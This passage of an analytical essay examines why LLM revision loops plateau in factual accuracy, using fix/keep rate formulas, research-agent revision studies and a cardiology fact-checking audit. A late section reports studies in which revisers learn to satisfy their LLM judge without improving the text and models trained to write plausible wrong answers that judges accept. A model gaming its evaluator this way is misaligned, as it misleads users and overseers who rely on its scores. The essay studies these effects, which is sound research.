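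GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. It had one of the best first answers and fixed about half of its failures in round 1, but it fixed only about 9% of the remaining failures in round 4. Its curve was flattening below 80% even though the feedback still listed every failed item. Lee and colleagues' 10,000-token cap for reasoning models may have cut some of its answers short. The grader, GPT-4.1, may also have kept failing some acceptable answers.

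### Whether newer models take up more

The best models have become better at acting on feedback. On RefineBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 reached final scores of 93.3%, 96.6% and 98.4%. In 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged 99.0% on the tasks in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Failure to act on explicit feedback can therefore limit models at this level only slightly, at least on tasks like these.

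Newer models do not always score higher, however. GPT-4.1 finished RefineBench at 95.5%, well ahead of GPT-5. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, averaged 75.8% on the exact-feedback tasks, above the much newer Qwen3.7 Plus (69.0%) and DeepSeek V4 Flash (74.0%). Size alone does not predict the score either. Very small models do badly almost everywhere, though, which fits the finding by Long and colleagues that a model needs a certain level of ability before external feedback helps it revise.

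Models also act on feedback less often when it is less tidy. Besides the planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 1,000 more naturalistic cases. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% of these without feedback and 89% with it, compared with over 95% of the planted errors with feedback. The smaller Qwen3-8B resolved 26% of the naturalistic cases without feedback and 53% with it. The models had only one attempt, so another round might have fixed some of these failures.

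Failure to act on feedback is therefore a likely cause of plateaus when the reviser is a small or older model, as in ISQA and many systems that use a cheap model. It is a weaker explanation when the reviser is a leading 2026 model and the feedback states the correct fact. But none of these experiments tested such a model over several rounds on a long factual text, where it has to act on a dozen comments at once without changing anything else.

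## Third explanation, that revisions add errors as well as removing them

A reviser that acts on every comment can still leave a text no more accurate than before. Suppose the Apollo checker correctly reports that the text names the wrong ocean, and the reviser rewrites the whole sentence. The rewrite corrects "Atlantic" to "Pacific" but also changes the correct date, "24 July", to "26 July", so the number of errors stays the same. If this happens often enough, further rounds of revision stop reducing errors. New errors can come from a checker that wrongly flags true claims, or from a careless rewrite even when every comment is correct.

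### The fix rate and the keep rate

The fix rate, f, is the chance that a round of revision corrects something wrong, and the keep rate, k, is the chance that something right stays right through the round. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced both measures for models that revise their own answers, with f named the Critique Score and k the Confidence Level. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used them to derive a formula for accuracy over many rounds.

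Write A(t) for the share of answers that are right after round t. These are the right answers that the round kept plus the wrong ones that it fixed:

A(t) = k × A(t−1) + f × (1 − A(t−1))

Accuracy stops changing when it reaches a level U that a further round leaves as it is. Putting U on both sides gives U = kU + f(1 − U), and therefore:

U = f / (1 − k + f)

Subtracting U from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance from U by k − f. If we call this factor a, then:

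A(t) = U − aᵗ × (U − A(0))

Suppose 60 of a text's 100 claims are true, the keep rate is 0.95 and the fix rate is 0.40. The first round fixes 16 of the 40 false claims and spoils 3 of the 60 true ones, so accuracy rises to 0.73. The next two rounds raise it to 0.80 and 0.84. The ceiling is 0.40 / 0.45, or about 0.89. At that level, each round spoils 5% of about 89 true claims and fixes 40% of about 11 false ones. Both amount to between four and five claims, so they cancel out and accuracy stops rising.

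If the reviser never spoiled a true claim, k would be 1, and the ceiling would also be 1 for any fix rate above zero. Spoiling one true claim in twenty each round is therefore enough to leave about 11% of the text wrong, however many rounds are run. The damage also makes the curve flatten sooner, because each round closes a share 1 − k + f of the remaining distance to the ceiling. That share is 45% in this example and would be 40% without the damage.

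### A ceiling that ignores the first draft

The formula for U does not include the starting accuracy A(0), so a good draft and a terrible one should end up equally accurate if the same reviser works on them for long enough. The table uses the same rates as before, except in the last row.

| Accuracy after round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim false at first | 0 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
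| 60% true at first | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 95% true at first | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 60% true at first, keep rate of 1 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A draft that starts above the ceiling gets worse. The reviser hasn't changed, but it has few errors to fix and many true claims to spoil. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, states the condition for a round to help:

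f > (1 − k) × A / (1 − A)

When 75% of answers are right, revision raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than three times the share of right answers it spoils. When 95% are right, the share it fixes has to be more than 19 times as high. At that level, a reviser that spoils more than one in 19 right answers will lower accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

Several of the models measured in 2024 are in this position. The table shows results on school mathematics problems when Yang and colleagues simply asked each model the question again. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the measured rates.

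| Model | Keep rate | Fix rate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one round | Calculated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 91.7% | 44.9% | 71.0% | 78.1% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.9% | 7.5% | 95.7% | 95.9% | 99% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 95.9% | 5.6% | 61.2% | 60.9% | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.8% | 23.9% | 93.6% | 92.1% | 88% |

GPT-4 Turbo kept a larger share of its right answers than Llama 3 8B did, and fixed almost a quarter of its wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell, because it started with so few wrong answers that it fixed fewer than it introduced. Qwen2.5 72B rarely fixed a wrong answer, but it has the highest accuracy ceiling because it hardly ever changed a right answer to a wrong one.

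Raising the fix rate tends to lower the keep rate, and vice versa. Prompting Llama 3 8B to look for mistakes raised its fix rate on these problems by 3 points, to 47.9%, but cut its keep rate by 14 points, to 77.7%. By the formula, this lowers the ceiling from 84% to 68%, below the model's accuracy before any revision. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered the fix rate and raised the keep rate. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they put worked examples in the prompt, but they were able to raise both rates by training a model on right and wrong first answers paired with the correct final answer.

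### How well the curve fits

To test the formula, Yang and colleagues estimated both rates from a single round, used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and compared the predictions with the measured accuracy. They used eight models and eight datasets covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge. They tested only some of the 64 possible combinations, including all eight models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and GLM4-9B on all eight datasets.

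The measured curves followed the predicted ones closely, and accuracy approached the calculated ceiling without passing it. However, the curves were compared by eye, and the paper reports no measure of the gap between them. Many smooth curves that rise and flatten would look similar over five rounds.

A separate experiment is more convincing because it tests the odd prediction that the first draft's accuracy doesn't affect the final accuracy. The researchers set Llama 3 8B's initial accuracy at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% by choosing which right and wrong answers to give it. Accuracy converged on the same final value in all six cases. When the prompt was "Are you sure?", the model's accuracy on mathematics problems started above its limit and fell towards it, which the formula also allows.

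In all these tests, models revised their own answers without external feedback. Yang and colleagues expect external feedback to do better, because a perfect judge would identify which answers to leave alone and so raise the keep rate to 1. They simulated such a judge by preventing any further change once an answer was right, and accuracy rose well above the ordinary ceiling. Gou and colleagues used the same safeguard in the variant of CRITIC that revised only wrong answers.

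Actual feedback can also lower the keep rate. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. Revision alone broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when the prompt also contained material written by another model, Mistral. In arithmetic, Llama fixed 32 wrong answers and spoiled 114 right ones when given a worked solution by Mistral. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 and spoiled only 10. The rates therefore depend on the help a reviser receives, so rates measured for self-correction may not hold for a loop with a checker.

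### When the rates change between rounds

The curve also assumes that both rates stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues checked this for one model, Llama 3 8B, and found the rates nearly constant over several rounds. This was likely in their set-up because the model saw only its latest answer each time and received no information that could run out.

The fix rate would not stay constant if the feedback ran out. If the loop in the first example has no new comments after round 3, when accuracy is 0.84, but the reviser keeps rewriting, the fix rate drops to zero while the keep rate stays at 0.95. Accuracy then falls to 0.80 in round 4 and 0.76 in round 5. If the reviser instead leaves the text alone, accuracy stays at 0.84. The first and third explanations can therefore combine to make accuracy rise and then fall, which neither constant rates nor exhausted feedback would do alone.

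A forecast from the first round is too optimistic when some errors are harder to fix than others, because most of the early fixes are to easy errors. Suppose half the claims have a fix rate of 0.70 and the other half 0.10, with a keep rate of 0.95 for both. If both halves start equally accurate, the average fix rate in the first round is 0.40, and the formula gives the same ceiling as before, 0.89. But the easy half will settle at an accuracy of 0.93 and the hard half at 0.67, for an average of 0.80. The final accuracy still doesn't depend on the first draft, since that is true of each half.

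*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) gives an example of a falling fix rate. It reports that DeepSeek corrected 20% of its errors in the first round of reflection and gained little afterwards, whereas a constant rate would have corrected about 49% by round 3. GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving and reached 68% and 61%. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make fewer calculation mistakes, and that their remaining errors are deeper ones in how they set up the problem. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's.

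The SEPAL results described earlier allow a rough check in a system with a separate critic. The first round had a fix rate of 0.24 and a keep rate of 0.96. If those rates had stayed constant, accuracy would have reached 81.2% after four rounds and eventually leveled off at 84.4%, but it reached only 76.3%. The first round's rate of new errors is too low to explain that plateau, so the fix rate, the keep rate or both must have fallen.

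Nor is damage necessary for a plateau. The models in *Feedback Friction* levelled off even though they revised only their wrong answers.

Where errors added by revision help explain why gains level off, individual answers should keep changing after average accuracy has stabilized. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) describes this pattern in models revising without external feedback. Accuracy seldom rose much after the first one or two rounds and often fluctuated, for example when a model corrected one mistake in the first round and made a different one in the third.

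### Damage to long research reports

A short answer contains little that a revision could make wrong. A long report may contain a hundred claims, and a comment usually concerns only one or two of them. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the other claims during revision. They used a test they called MR DRE to study five research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports with citations.

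The questions came with expert checklists of what a good report should cover, averaging 13 to 26 items. A judging model marked each item as absent, partly covered or fully covered. Another model, acting as the user, then sent one of three kinds of feedback: a request to add or correct something the report had missed, a request about format, or a bare instruction to reflect and revise.

For requests about content, two rates capture the result:

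incorporation rate = requested items fully covered after revision / requested items

break rate = items covered before whose score fell / items covered before

The table shows the results of one revision. The incorporation rate measures how much of the feedback the agent took up. For format requests, the judge decided only whether the agent had followed them. The break rate is close to 1 − k, but it also counts drops from full to partial coverage.

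| Agent | Content requests met | Break rate, content | Break rate, format | Break rate, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

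The agents damaged 16% to 28% of what they had already covered, averaged over the three kinds of feedback. After a content request, every agent except DR Tulu covered less of the checklist than before, even though the agents had done what the user asked. The drop ranged from 0.9 to 11.5 percentage points, depending on the agent and the question set.

Revisions meant to change only the format can also change the content. In one case, a user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir. The new version was livelier but left out a paragraph explaining that the company's early revenue came mainly from government contracts.

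Some of the measured damage could be noise in the judge's marks. Two of the researchers reviewed 60 of its decisions, covering 30 items it had marked as broken, and agreed with about 96%. Noise alone would also produce a similar break rate under every kind of feedback, so the 8.5% rate for LangChain's agent after reflection limits how much noise there can be, at least for that agent.

Revision also made citations worse. Before revision, the average report by OpenAI's agent contained 64 claims, of which 29 had a citation and 21 had a citation that supported the claim. After one content request, the average report had about 56 claims, 23 with a citation and 11 with a supporting one. The supported share of cited claims fell from about 70% to 50%. Sonar's agent dropped all its citations in 68% of reports after an instruction to reflect. A claim without a supporting link may still be true, so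 these figures don't directly measure new falsehoods, but readers can check less of the revised report.

### Losing earlier corrections

Chen and colleagues also ran three successive revisions on 75 of the questions, each with a new content request. They compared the results with an ideal agent that meets every request and damages nothing. By the last revision, the five agents were 9 to 26 points behind it. The Tongyi and Sonar agents made little or no progress overall. In the other three, the break rate fell from an average of 33% to 21%, and coverage gradually rose.

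The agents also undid their own corrections. After one revision, Sonar's reports satisfied 90% of the requests made so far, but after three they satisfied only 66%, although the earlier requests were still in the prompt. We would expect about this much loss from the break rate. If an agent meets 90% of new requests and loses 30% of earlier corrections in each later round, the share still in place after three rounds is the average of 90%, 63% and 44%, or 66%. The agents seem to have broken corrected passages about as often as any other part of the report.

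When feedback contained more items, coverage gains were larger and the break rate was lower. Revising in response to a single comment fixes at most one gap but puts the whole report at risk, so it makes sense to collect comments and revise less often.

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on two of the agents. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's comment into a step-by-step editing plan, with an instruction to change nothing else. In the second, they gave the revision to a separate model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could search the web but had no special training in writing research reports. The table shows the changes from the first draft for content requests, in percentage points.

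| Agent and remedy | Break rate | Change in coverage | Change in citation support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no remedy | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| OpenAI, editing plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu, no remedy | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu, editing plan | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither remedy is enough, since revision still damaged about a tenth of the covered items and often made citations worse. But the separate reviser cut the break rate by almost two thirds, and coverage rose instead of falling. Much of the damage to content therefore came from how the agents revised, and they could have acted on the feedback without it. The decline in citation quality needs another remedy, and the researchers don't yet know its cause.

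All five agents date from 2025, and some ran on small models. In a trial of only ten questions, the larger o3 version of OpenAI's agent still had a break rate of 19.1% after content requests. Leading models from late 2026 may have much lower break rates.

### Lost claims and false claims

A missing paragraph and a false statement both lower the keep rate, but they affect factual precision differently, which matters when we apply the formula to FactCorrector. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had people compare 30 drafts with the system's corrections. The drafts averaged 2.30 false claims and 4.40 true ones, a precision of about 0.66. The system corrected 67.4% of the false claims and preserved 60.9% of the true ones.

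Putting f = 0.674 and k = 0.609 into the formula gives a ceiling of 0.674 / 1.065, or 0.63, so the loop should make these drafts slightly worse. But precision rose with all four models in the automatic tests on answers from the same collection. With Mixtral, for example, it rose from 0.70 to 0.93.

The audit covered only 30 drafts, so each rate has a standard error of six or seven points. The result also depends on how partly preserved claims are counted. The annotators put a further 9.2% of the true claims in this category, and counting them as kept raises the ceiling to 0.69. But the main problem is that the formula treats every true claim the reviser failed to preserve as if it had become false. The reviser probably just deleted many of them, which lowers precision less than making them false would.

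A better count gives each true claim three possible outcomes: the reviser keeps it, deletes it or turns it into something false. Then:

precision = (kept + fixed) / (kept + fixed + turned false + still false)

In the audit, an average of 2.68 true claims stayed true after revision and the system corrected 1.55 false ones, for a total of 4.23 true claims. Another 0.75 false claims remained uncorrected. The other 1.72 claims were true in the draft, but the system either deleted them or made them false, and the audit does not report how many fell into each group.

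*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) measured that split in documents that models had edited repeatedly. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage by two weaker models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, the share was only 22% to 27%, and most of the damage was content that the models had distorted or made up. The table applies shares like these to the audit.

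| Share of lost true claims that the reviser deleted | True claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.47 | 0.63 |
| 25% | 4.23 | 2.04 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 4.23 | 1.27 | 0.77 |
| All | 4.23 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Precision rises above the original 0.66 unless more than about 85% of the lost claims became false. The number of true claims falls from 4.40 to 4.23 in every row, so the gain in precision comes from fewer false claims in a shorter text. The middle rows are only illustrations, because their shares come from a different task. They still suggest caution about newer models, since a strong model may damage less of a text overall but make some of the damaged claims false instead of deleting them.

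New claims also affected the score. With Mixtral, the average answer in the automatic tests grew from 8 claims to 15. If the audit's rates applied here, only about 5 of the roughly 14 supported claims in the final text would have come from the draft, and the other 9 would be new. Neither the fix rate nor the keep rate covers new claims, which can make the gains level off if each round adds new errors.

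The distinction between deleted and false claims matters more over several rounds. The table uses the earlier example of a text with 60 true and 40 false claims, a fix rate of 0.40 and a loss of 5% of true claims per round. The reviser is assumed to add nothing new.

| After round | True / false, if lost claims become false | Precision | True / false, if lost claims disappear | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
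| 0 | 60 / 40 | 0.60 | 60 / 40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 73 / 27 | 0.73 | 73 / 24 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 84 / 16 | 0.84 | 81 / 9 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 87 / 13 | 0.87 | 78 / 3 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 89 / 11 | 0.89 | 63 / 0 | 1.00 |

If lost claims become false, precision stalls at 0.89. If they disappear, precision approaches 1, while the number of true claims peaks around round 3 and then shrinks, slowly at first and by almost 5% a round towards round 10. Deletion can therefore explain a plateau or decline in a score that rises with coverage, such as QuestEval or the checklist scores in MR DRE, but precision levels off below 1 only if the reviser makes true claims false or adds new false ones.

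## Fourth explanation, that the checker misses errors and raises false alarms

The fourth explanation is that the checker makes mistakes. Suppose a text falsely claims that Apollo 11 splashed down in the Atlantic, and the checker's search returns a page about Apollo 9, which did land there. The checker accepts the claim, so the reviser gets no feedback about it and the error stays in the text. A checker can also flag a true claim, which the reviser may then replace with a false one. Either mistake can keep a text from becoming fully accurate, even if the reviser follows the feedback exactly.

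Most studies of revision loops can't measure the checker's misses and false alarms, because they use the checker itself to count errors. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) reviewed the flagged claims by hand in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*.

### A loop audited claim by claim

The study used 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology, published between 2021 and 2025. A hundred questions describe a patient, based on published case reports, and the other 60 ask for facts such as thresholds. The loop has five stages:

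1. GPT-5.4 answers the question from memory in six or seven sentences, with an instruction not to hedge.
2. GPT-4.1 mini splits the answer into claims and sets aside those about the individual patient, which a guideline can't confirm.
3. The system retrieves five guideline passages for each remaining claim.
4. GPT-4.1 mini labels each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the answer to fix the refuted claims, and the system checks the new version. The loop stops when no claim is refuted, or after three rewrites.

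Masimov and colleagues compared four ways of retrieving passages. The first kept large tables whole, and the second split them into single recommendations. The third also limited the search to the relevant guideline, and the fourth to the relevant section of it. They ran each set-up three times, producing 1,920 final answers in total. Within each run, all four set-ups checked the same first drafts, and each run had its own set of drafts.

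The first check flagged 606 claims. The table shows what the audit found.

| Finding | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True error: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| Checker's mistake: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source, with no direct contradiction in the guideline | 50 | 8% |
| Follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

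About half of the errors the checker flagged were real. Better retrieval helped only a little. The share of flagged errors that were real was 44.7% with whole tables and 50.6% with the search limited to the right section.

The task is hard because most of the true errors were close to correct. The 284 flags covered 59 distinct errors. Of these, 25 were wrong numbers, such as a shifted threshold, and 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only six cited a part of the guideline for something it doesn't contain.

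GPT-5.4, a stronger checker, made many of the same mistakes. Given the same passages, it also refuted 234 of the 284 true errors, but also 113 of the 235 claims that the first checker had flagged by mistake. Acting only on claims that both models refuted would have raised the share of those acted on that were true errors from 47% to 61%, but would have meant ignoring 50 true errors.

### How a correct claim becomes an error

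The same claim often appeared in several runs or set-ups, so the 606 flags concern only 160 distinct claims. The table shows what happened to the 59 true errors and to the 75 correct claims that the checker flagged by mistake.

| Outcome | True errors | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the final answer | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened to a vaguer or narrower claim | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way, by rewriting | 4 | 15 |
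| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged when the rounds ran out | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |

The loop therefore corrected 38 errors and turned 15 correct claims into errors. The paper gives these outcomes only as totals, but an invented example shows how a false alarm can do this:

1. A draft about Apollo 11 correctly says that the astronauts walked on the Moon for about two and a half hours.
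2. The search returns a page saying that they spent 21 and a half hours on the surface, which includes the time inside the lander.
3. The checker treats the two figures as a contradiction and flags the claim.
4. The reviser changes the text to say that the astronauts walked for 21 and a half hours.
5. In the next round, the search returns the same page. The figures now match, so the checker accepts the claim.

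If the checker flags nothing else, the loop stops there. A reviser that followed feedback better would have made the same change, so this damage has a different cause from the careless rewriting described under the third explanation.

Resistance to feedback can even help when the checker is wrong. GPT-5.4 left 12 of the 75 correct claims unchanged but only one of the 59 true errors. It seems to have recognised some of the bad feedback, though it still changed most of the correct claims.

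### Nothing left to flag and nothing left wrong

A loop has converged when the checker no longer flags anything. In this study, that took an average of 1.30 rounds, and between 85% and 95% of loops converged, depending on the set-up. (These figures probably cover only the answers that needed correction, since 96% to 99% of all final answers contained no flagged claims.)

An answer can converge because the reviser fixed the error, because it made the claim too vague to contradict, or because the checker overlooked the error. We can't tell from the number of rounds which of these happened.

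The checker often missed errors. A single run caught well under half of the 59 distinct errors, and three runs together caught most but not all of them. Some of this difference arises because an error in one run's draft might not appear in the next. But the 59 include only errors that some run or set-up flagged, so the count leaves out any that the checker always missed.

To look for missed errors, an internist reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing any model's verdict. Five were wrong. The sample deliberately included 11 claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed. Three of these were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. After adjusting for this sampling, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

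A checker that misses most errors can have such a low miss rate among accepted claims because most claims are true to begin with. The checker accepted 14,274 claims, of which 3.2%, or about 452, were errors it missed. Adding the 284 errors it caught gives 736 errors among 14,880 claims, or about 5%. The checker therefore caught 39% of the errors. Accepting every claim would have given a miss rate of only 5%.

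The same arithmetic suggests that feedback becomes less reliable as a text improves. Write e for the share of claims that are wrong, c for the chance that the checker catches an error, and a for the chance that it flags anything else. Then:

share of flags that are true errors = c × e / (c × e + a × (1 − e))

In this study, c was about 0.39 and a was about 0.023. The table shows the result if both stay constant as the text changes.

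| Claims that are wrong | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that are true errors | 81% | 65% | 47% | 30% | 15% |

When a draft has many errors, most of the checker's feedback is right. After a few successful rounds, most of it could be wrong, even though the checker has not become worse. This would produce large early gains followed by a plateau, and perhaps a decline if the reviser kept following the feedback.

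### How much an imperfect checker still helped

Despite these problems, the loop improved the answers. The checker still flagged 76 claims in the final versions, of which 27 were correct. The other 49 were errors, spread over 32 answers (1.7% of the total). Of these errors, 26 remained from the drafts and 17 (35%) were introduced during correction.

Masimov and colleagues conclude that the loop reduced false content by roughly a factor of ten, from 284 false claims to 32 answers containing errors. This counts against the fourth explanation, because a checker that is wrong about half of its flags can evidently still remove many errors. But the factor of ten comes from comparing claims with answers, and the number of false claims fell from 284 to 49, a factor of about six.

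Both figures also leave out the errors that the checker never flagged. If the estimated 452 missed errors stayed in the text, the total fell from about 736 to about 500, or by roughly a third. The estimate is rough because it rests on five wrong claims found by a single reviewer, and the confidence interval allows a reduction of between a fifth and three fifths. Even so, most of the remaining errors were probably ones the reviser had never been asked to fix.

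More checking would cheaply find some of the errors the checker misses. Each answer cost less than two cents to produce, check and correct, so running the loop three times would add only a few cents. But it would also raise more false alarms, which a person or another system would have to sort through.

### Scoring a loop with its own checker

If the same checker guides the revisions and scores them, its mistakes can look like progress. Suppose all eight claims in the Apollo text are now true, but the checker wrongly rejects the length of the walk, so it measures a precision of 7/8. If the reviser changes the length to 21 and a half hours and the checker accepts it, measured precision rises to 8/8 while true precision falls to 7/8. FactCorrector keeps a rewrite if the score it computes rises, so it would keep this one.

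In each FactCorrector test, a single model checked, rewrote and scored the text, so the rise in precision includes both real corrections and changes that only made the text match the checker's judgments.

When a system keeps only the rewrites that score higher, random scoring errors also make those rewrites look better than they are. Suppose the rewrites are no better than the drafts, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. About half the rewrites will still score higher by chance, with an average apparent gain of almost 0.06. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports this effect in models that rewrote their own instructions. Most of the changes proposed after the first rewrite were harmful when tested on 600 separate questions, and the scores used to select changes overstated the gains.

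Scoring the final text again removes the benefit of a lucky score, but detecting a mistake that the checker makes every time requires a different checker. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used one, DeepSeek, in their test on 100 true claims. RAC preserved more of the claims than FactCorrector, both with Llama (77 to 60) and with gpt-oss (89 to 66). Yet with Llama on VELI5, FactCorrector had the higher measured precision, 0.97 compared with 0.91 for RAC. The two tests use different texts, but they suggest that the system with the better score may also damage more true claims.

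The reported results of FactCorrector's human evaluation don't show how many of the checker's flags were false alarms or how many errors it missed. The annotators received claims already marked as correct or incorrect, along with the retrieved passages, and judged what the rewrite had done to each claim, so they could see whether a flagged claim had changed appropriately.

In ISQA, the feedback and the scores overlap less because they come from different models and questions. But both still compare short answers by the words they share, so a summary that copies more of the paper's wording could do better on both without containing fewer errors.

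ISQA's checker was also weak. When Li and colleagues tested the feedback model on questions about scientific papers, its answers had a word-overlap score of 33% with the reference answers, and 23% of its outputs didn't follow the required format. A wrong answer from this model can put a true sentence on the list of non-facts. But replacing it with GPT-3.5 hardly changed the results (61.4% against 61.9% on QAGS), so either GPT-3.5 was no better at this task or the checker's quality wasn't what limited the summaries' accuracy.

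The human evaluation of ISQA is stronger evidence that its gains were real, because the annotators judged the sentences directly. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they only compared summaries made with feedback to summaries made without it, so the plateau at the fourth or fifth step appears only in the automatic scores. Nobody checked whether the number of factual errors stopped falling at the same point.

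### What a factuality score counts

Even a separate checker can give misleading scores. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared five methods of training models to be more factual. They didn't study revision loops, but they also measured factual precision, using web search results as evidence.

Many supported claims had nothing to do with the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model said it had no information about him and then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. These filler claims are true, so they raise precision. Every model that wrote long answers included them in roughly two fifths of its biographies.

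The table shows the average precision before and after removing support for irrelevant claims. Alpaca-Fact is a set of general requests for information.

| Model | Biographies | Biographies, relevance required | Alpaca-Fact | Alpaca-Fact, relevance required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
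| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |

On biographies, the untrained model goes from first place to fourth. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO goes from first to joint last. Most of the differences between models are too small to be statistically reliable, but the filter lowers every score by 4 to 15 points, far more than most of the training methods changed it. (The fifth method, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies because it answered in about three words.)

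The choice of evidence mattered even more. Checking the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points and moved FactGRPO and FLAME from below the untrained model to above it. Both checks used the same text, but Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported.

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, 97% of the automatic checker's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. The cardiology checker had the same weakness, with about 97% of its acceptances correct and only 47% of its rejections. This is a problem for a revision loop because the reviser acts on the rejections.

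False alarms can also make a score level off well below 100% even when the text has few errors left. If a third of rejections are mistaken, a measured precision of 70% could correspond to a true figure of about 80%. Once the real errors are fixed, a reviser can raise the score only by deleting or changing claims that were already right.

FactCorrector's answers often became much longer, so filler could have contributed to its gains too. Human annotators rated 97% of a sample of its corrections as fully relevant to the question, up from 90% of the original answers. This is some evidence against filler, but the sample had only 30 corrections and the annotators judged each answer as a whole.

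### Revisers that exploit their judge

Over several rounds, a reviser may also become better at satisfying the judge than at improving the text. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay and suggested changes, and another copy revised it. Three people then graded each version using the same criteria as the model.

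With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were still rising near the end. Neither model was trained during the experiment, so the effect came entirely from the exchange between judge and reviser.

GPT-3.5 was a much better judge when it saw each essay on its own, with scores that stayed close to human scores. The gap between its scores and the human scores was largest when the judge and reviser could both see the last three rounds, and it was no longer statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds. Prompt length mattered less than whether the judge and reviser saw the same history.

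Essay quality is partly a matter of taste, so these results may not carry over to factual errors. The judge and the human graders both reported steady improvement in grammar and punctuation, where there is usually a right answer. A checker that compares claims with retrieved passages should be harder to mislead in this way, especially if it sees only the current draft.

Checkers that work without evidence are more likely to miss errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes models trained to produce answers that would be accepted by a judge with no reference answer. The models learned to write plausible wrong answers, and using stronger judges or groups of judges did not solve the problem. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before reading the model's, the rate at which it accepted wrong answers fell from 71.9% to 1.2%.

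Testing a judge against human labels helps only if the test uses cases that weren't used to tune the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with people 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune its instructions, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. A loop built around that judge would have looked more reliable during development than it would have been in use.

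## Tests that tell the explanations apart

All four explanations predict a score that rises and then flattens, so the curve alone can't show which one is right. A better test is to wait until accuracy levels off, change one part of the loop, and see whether accuracy rises again. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

| Explanation | Supply new evidence | Supply complete, correct feedback | Lock accepted claims | Have an independent judge score the drafts | Does the text keep changing? |
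|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feedback has run out | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises | No gain | Same plateau | Only in wording |
| The reviser doesn't act on feedback | Little gain | Little gain | No gain | Same plateau | Hardly, and drafts may repeat |
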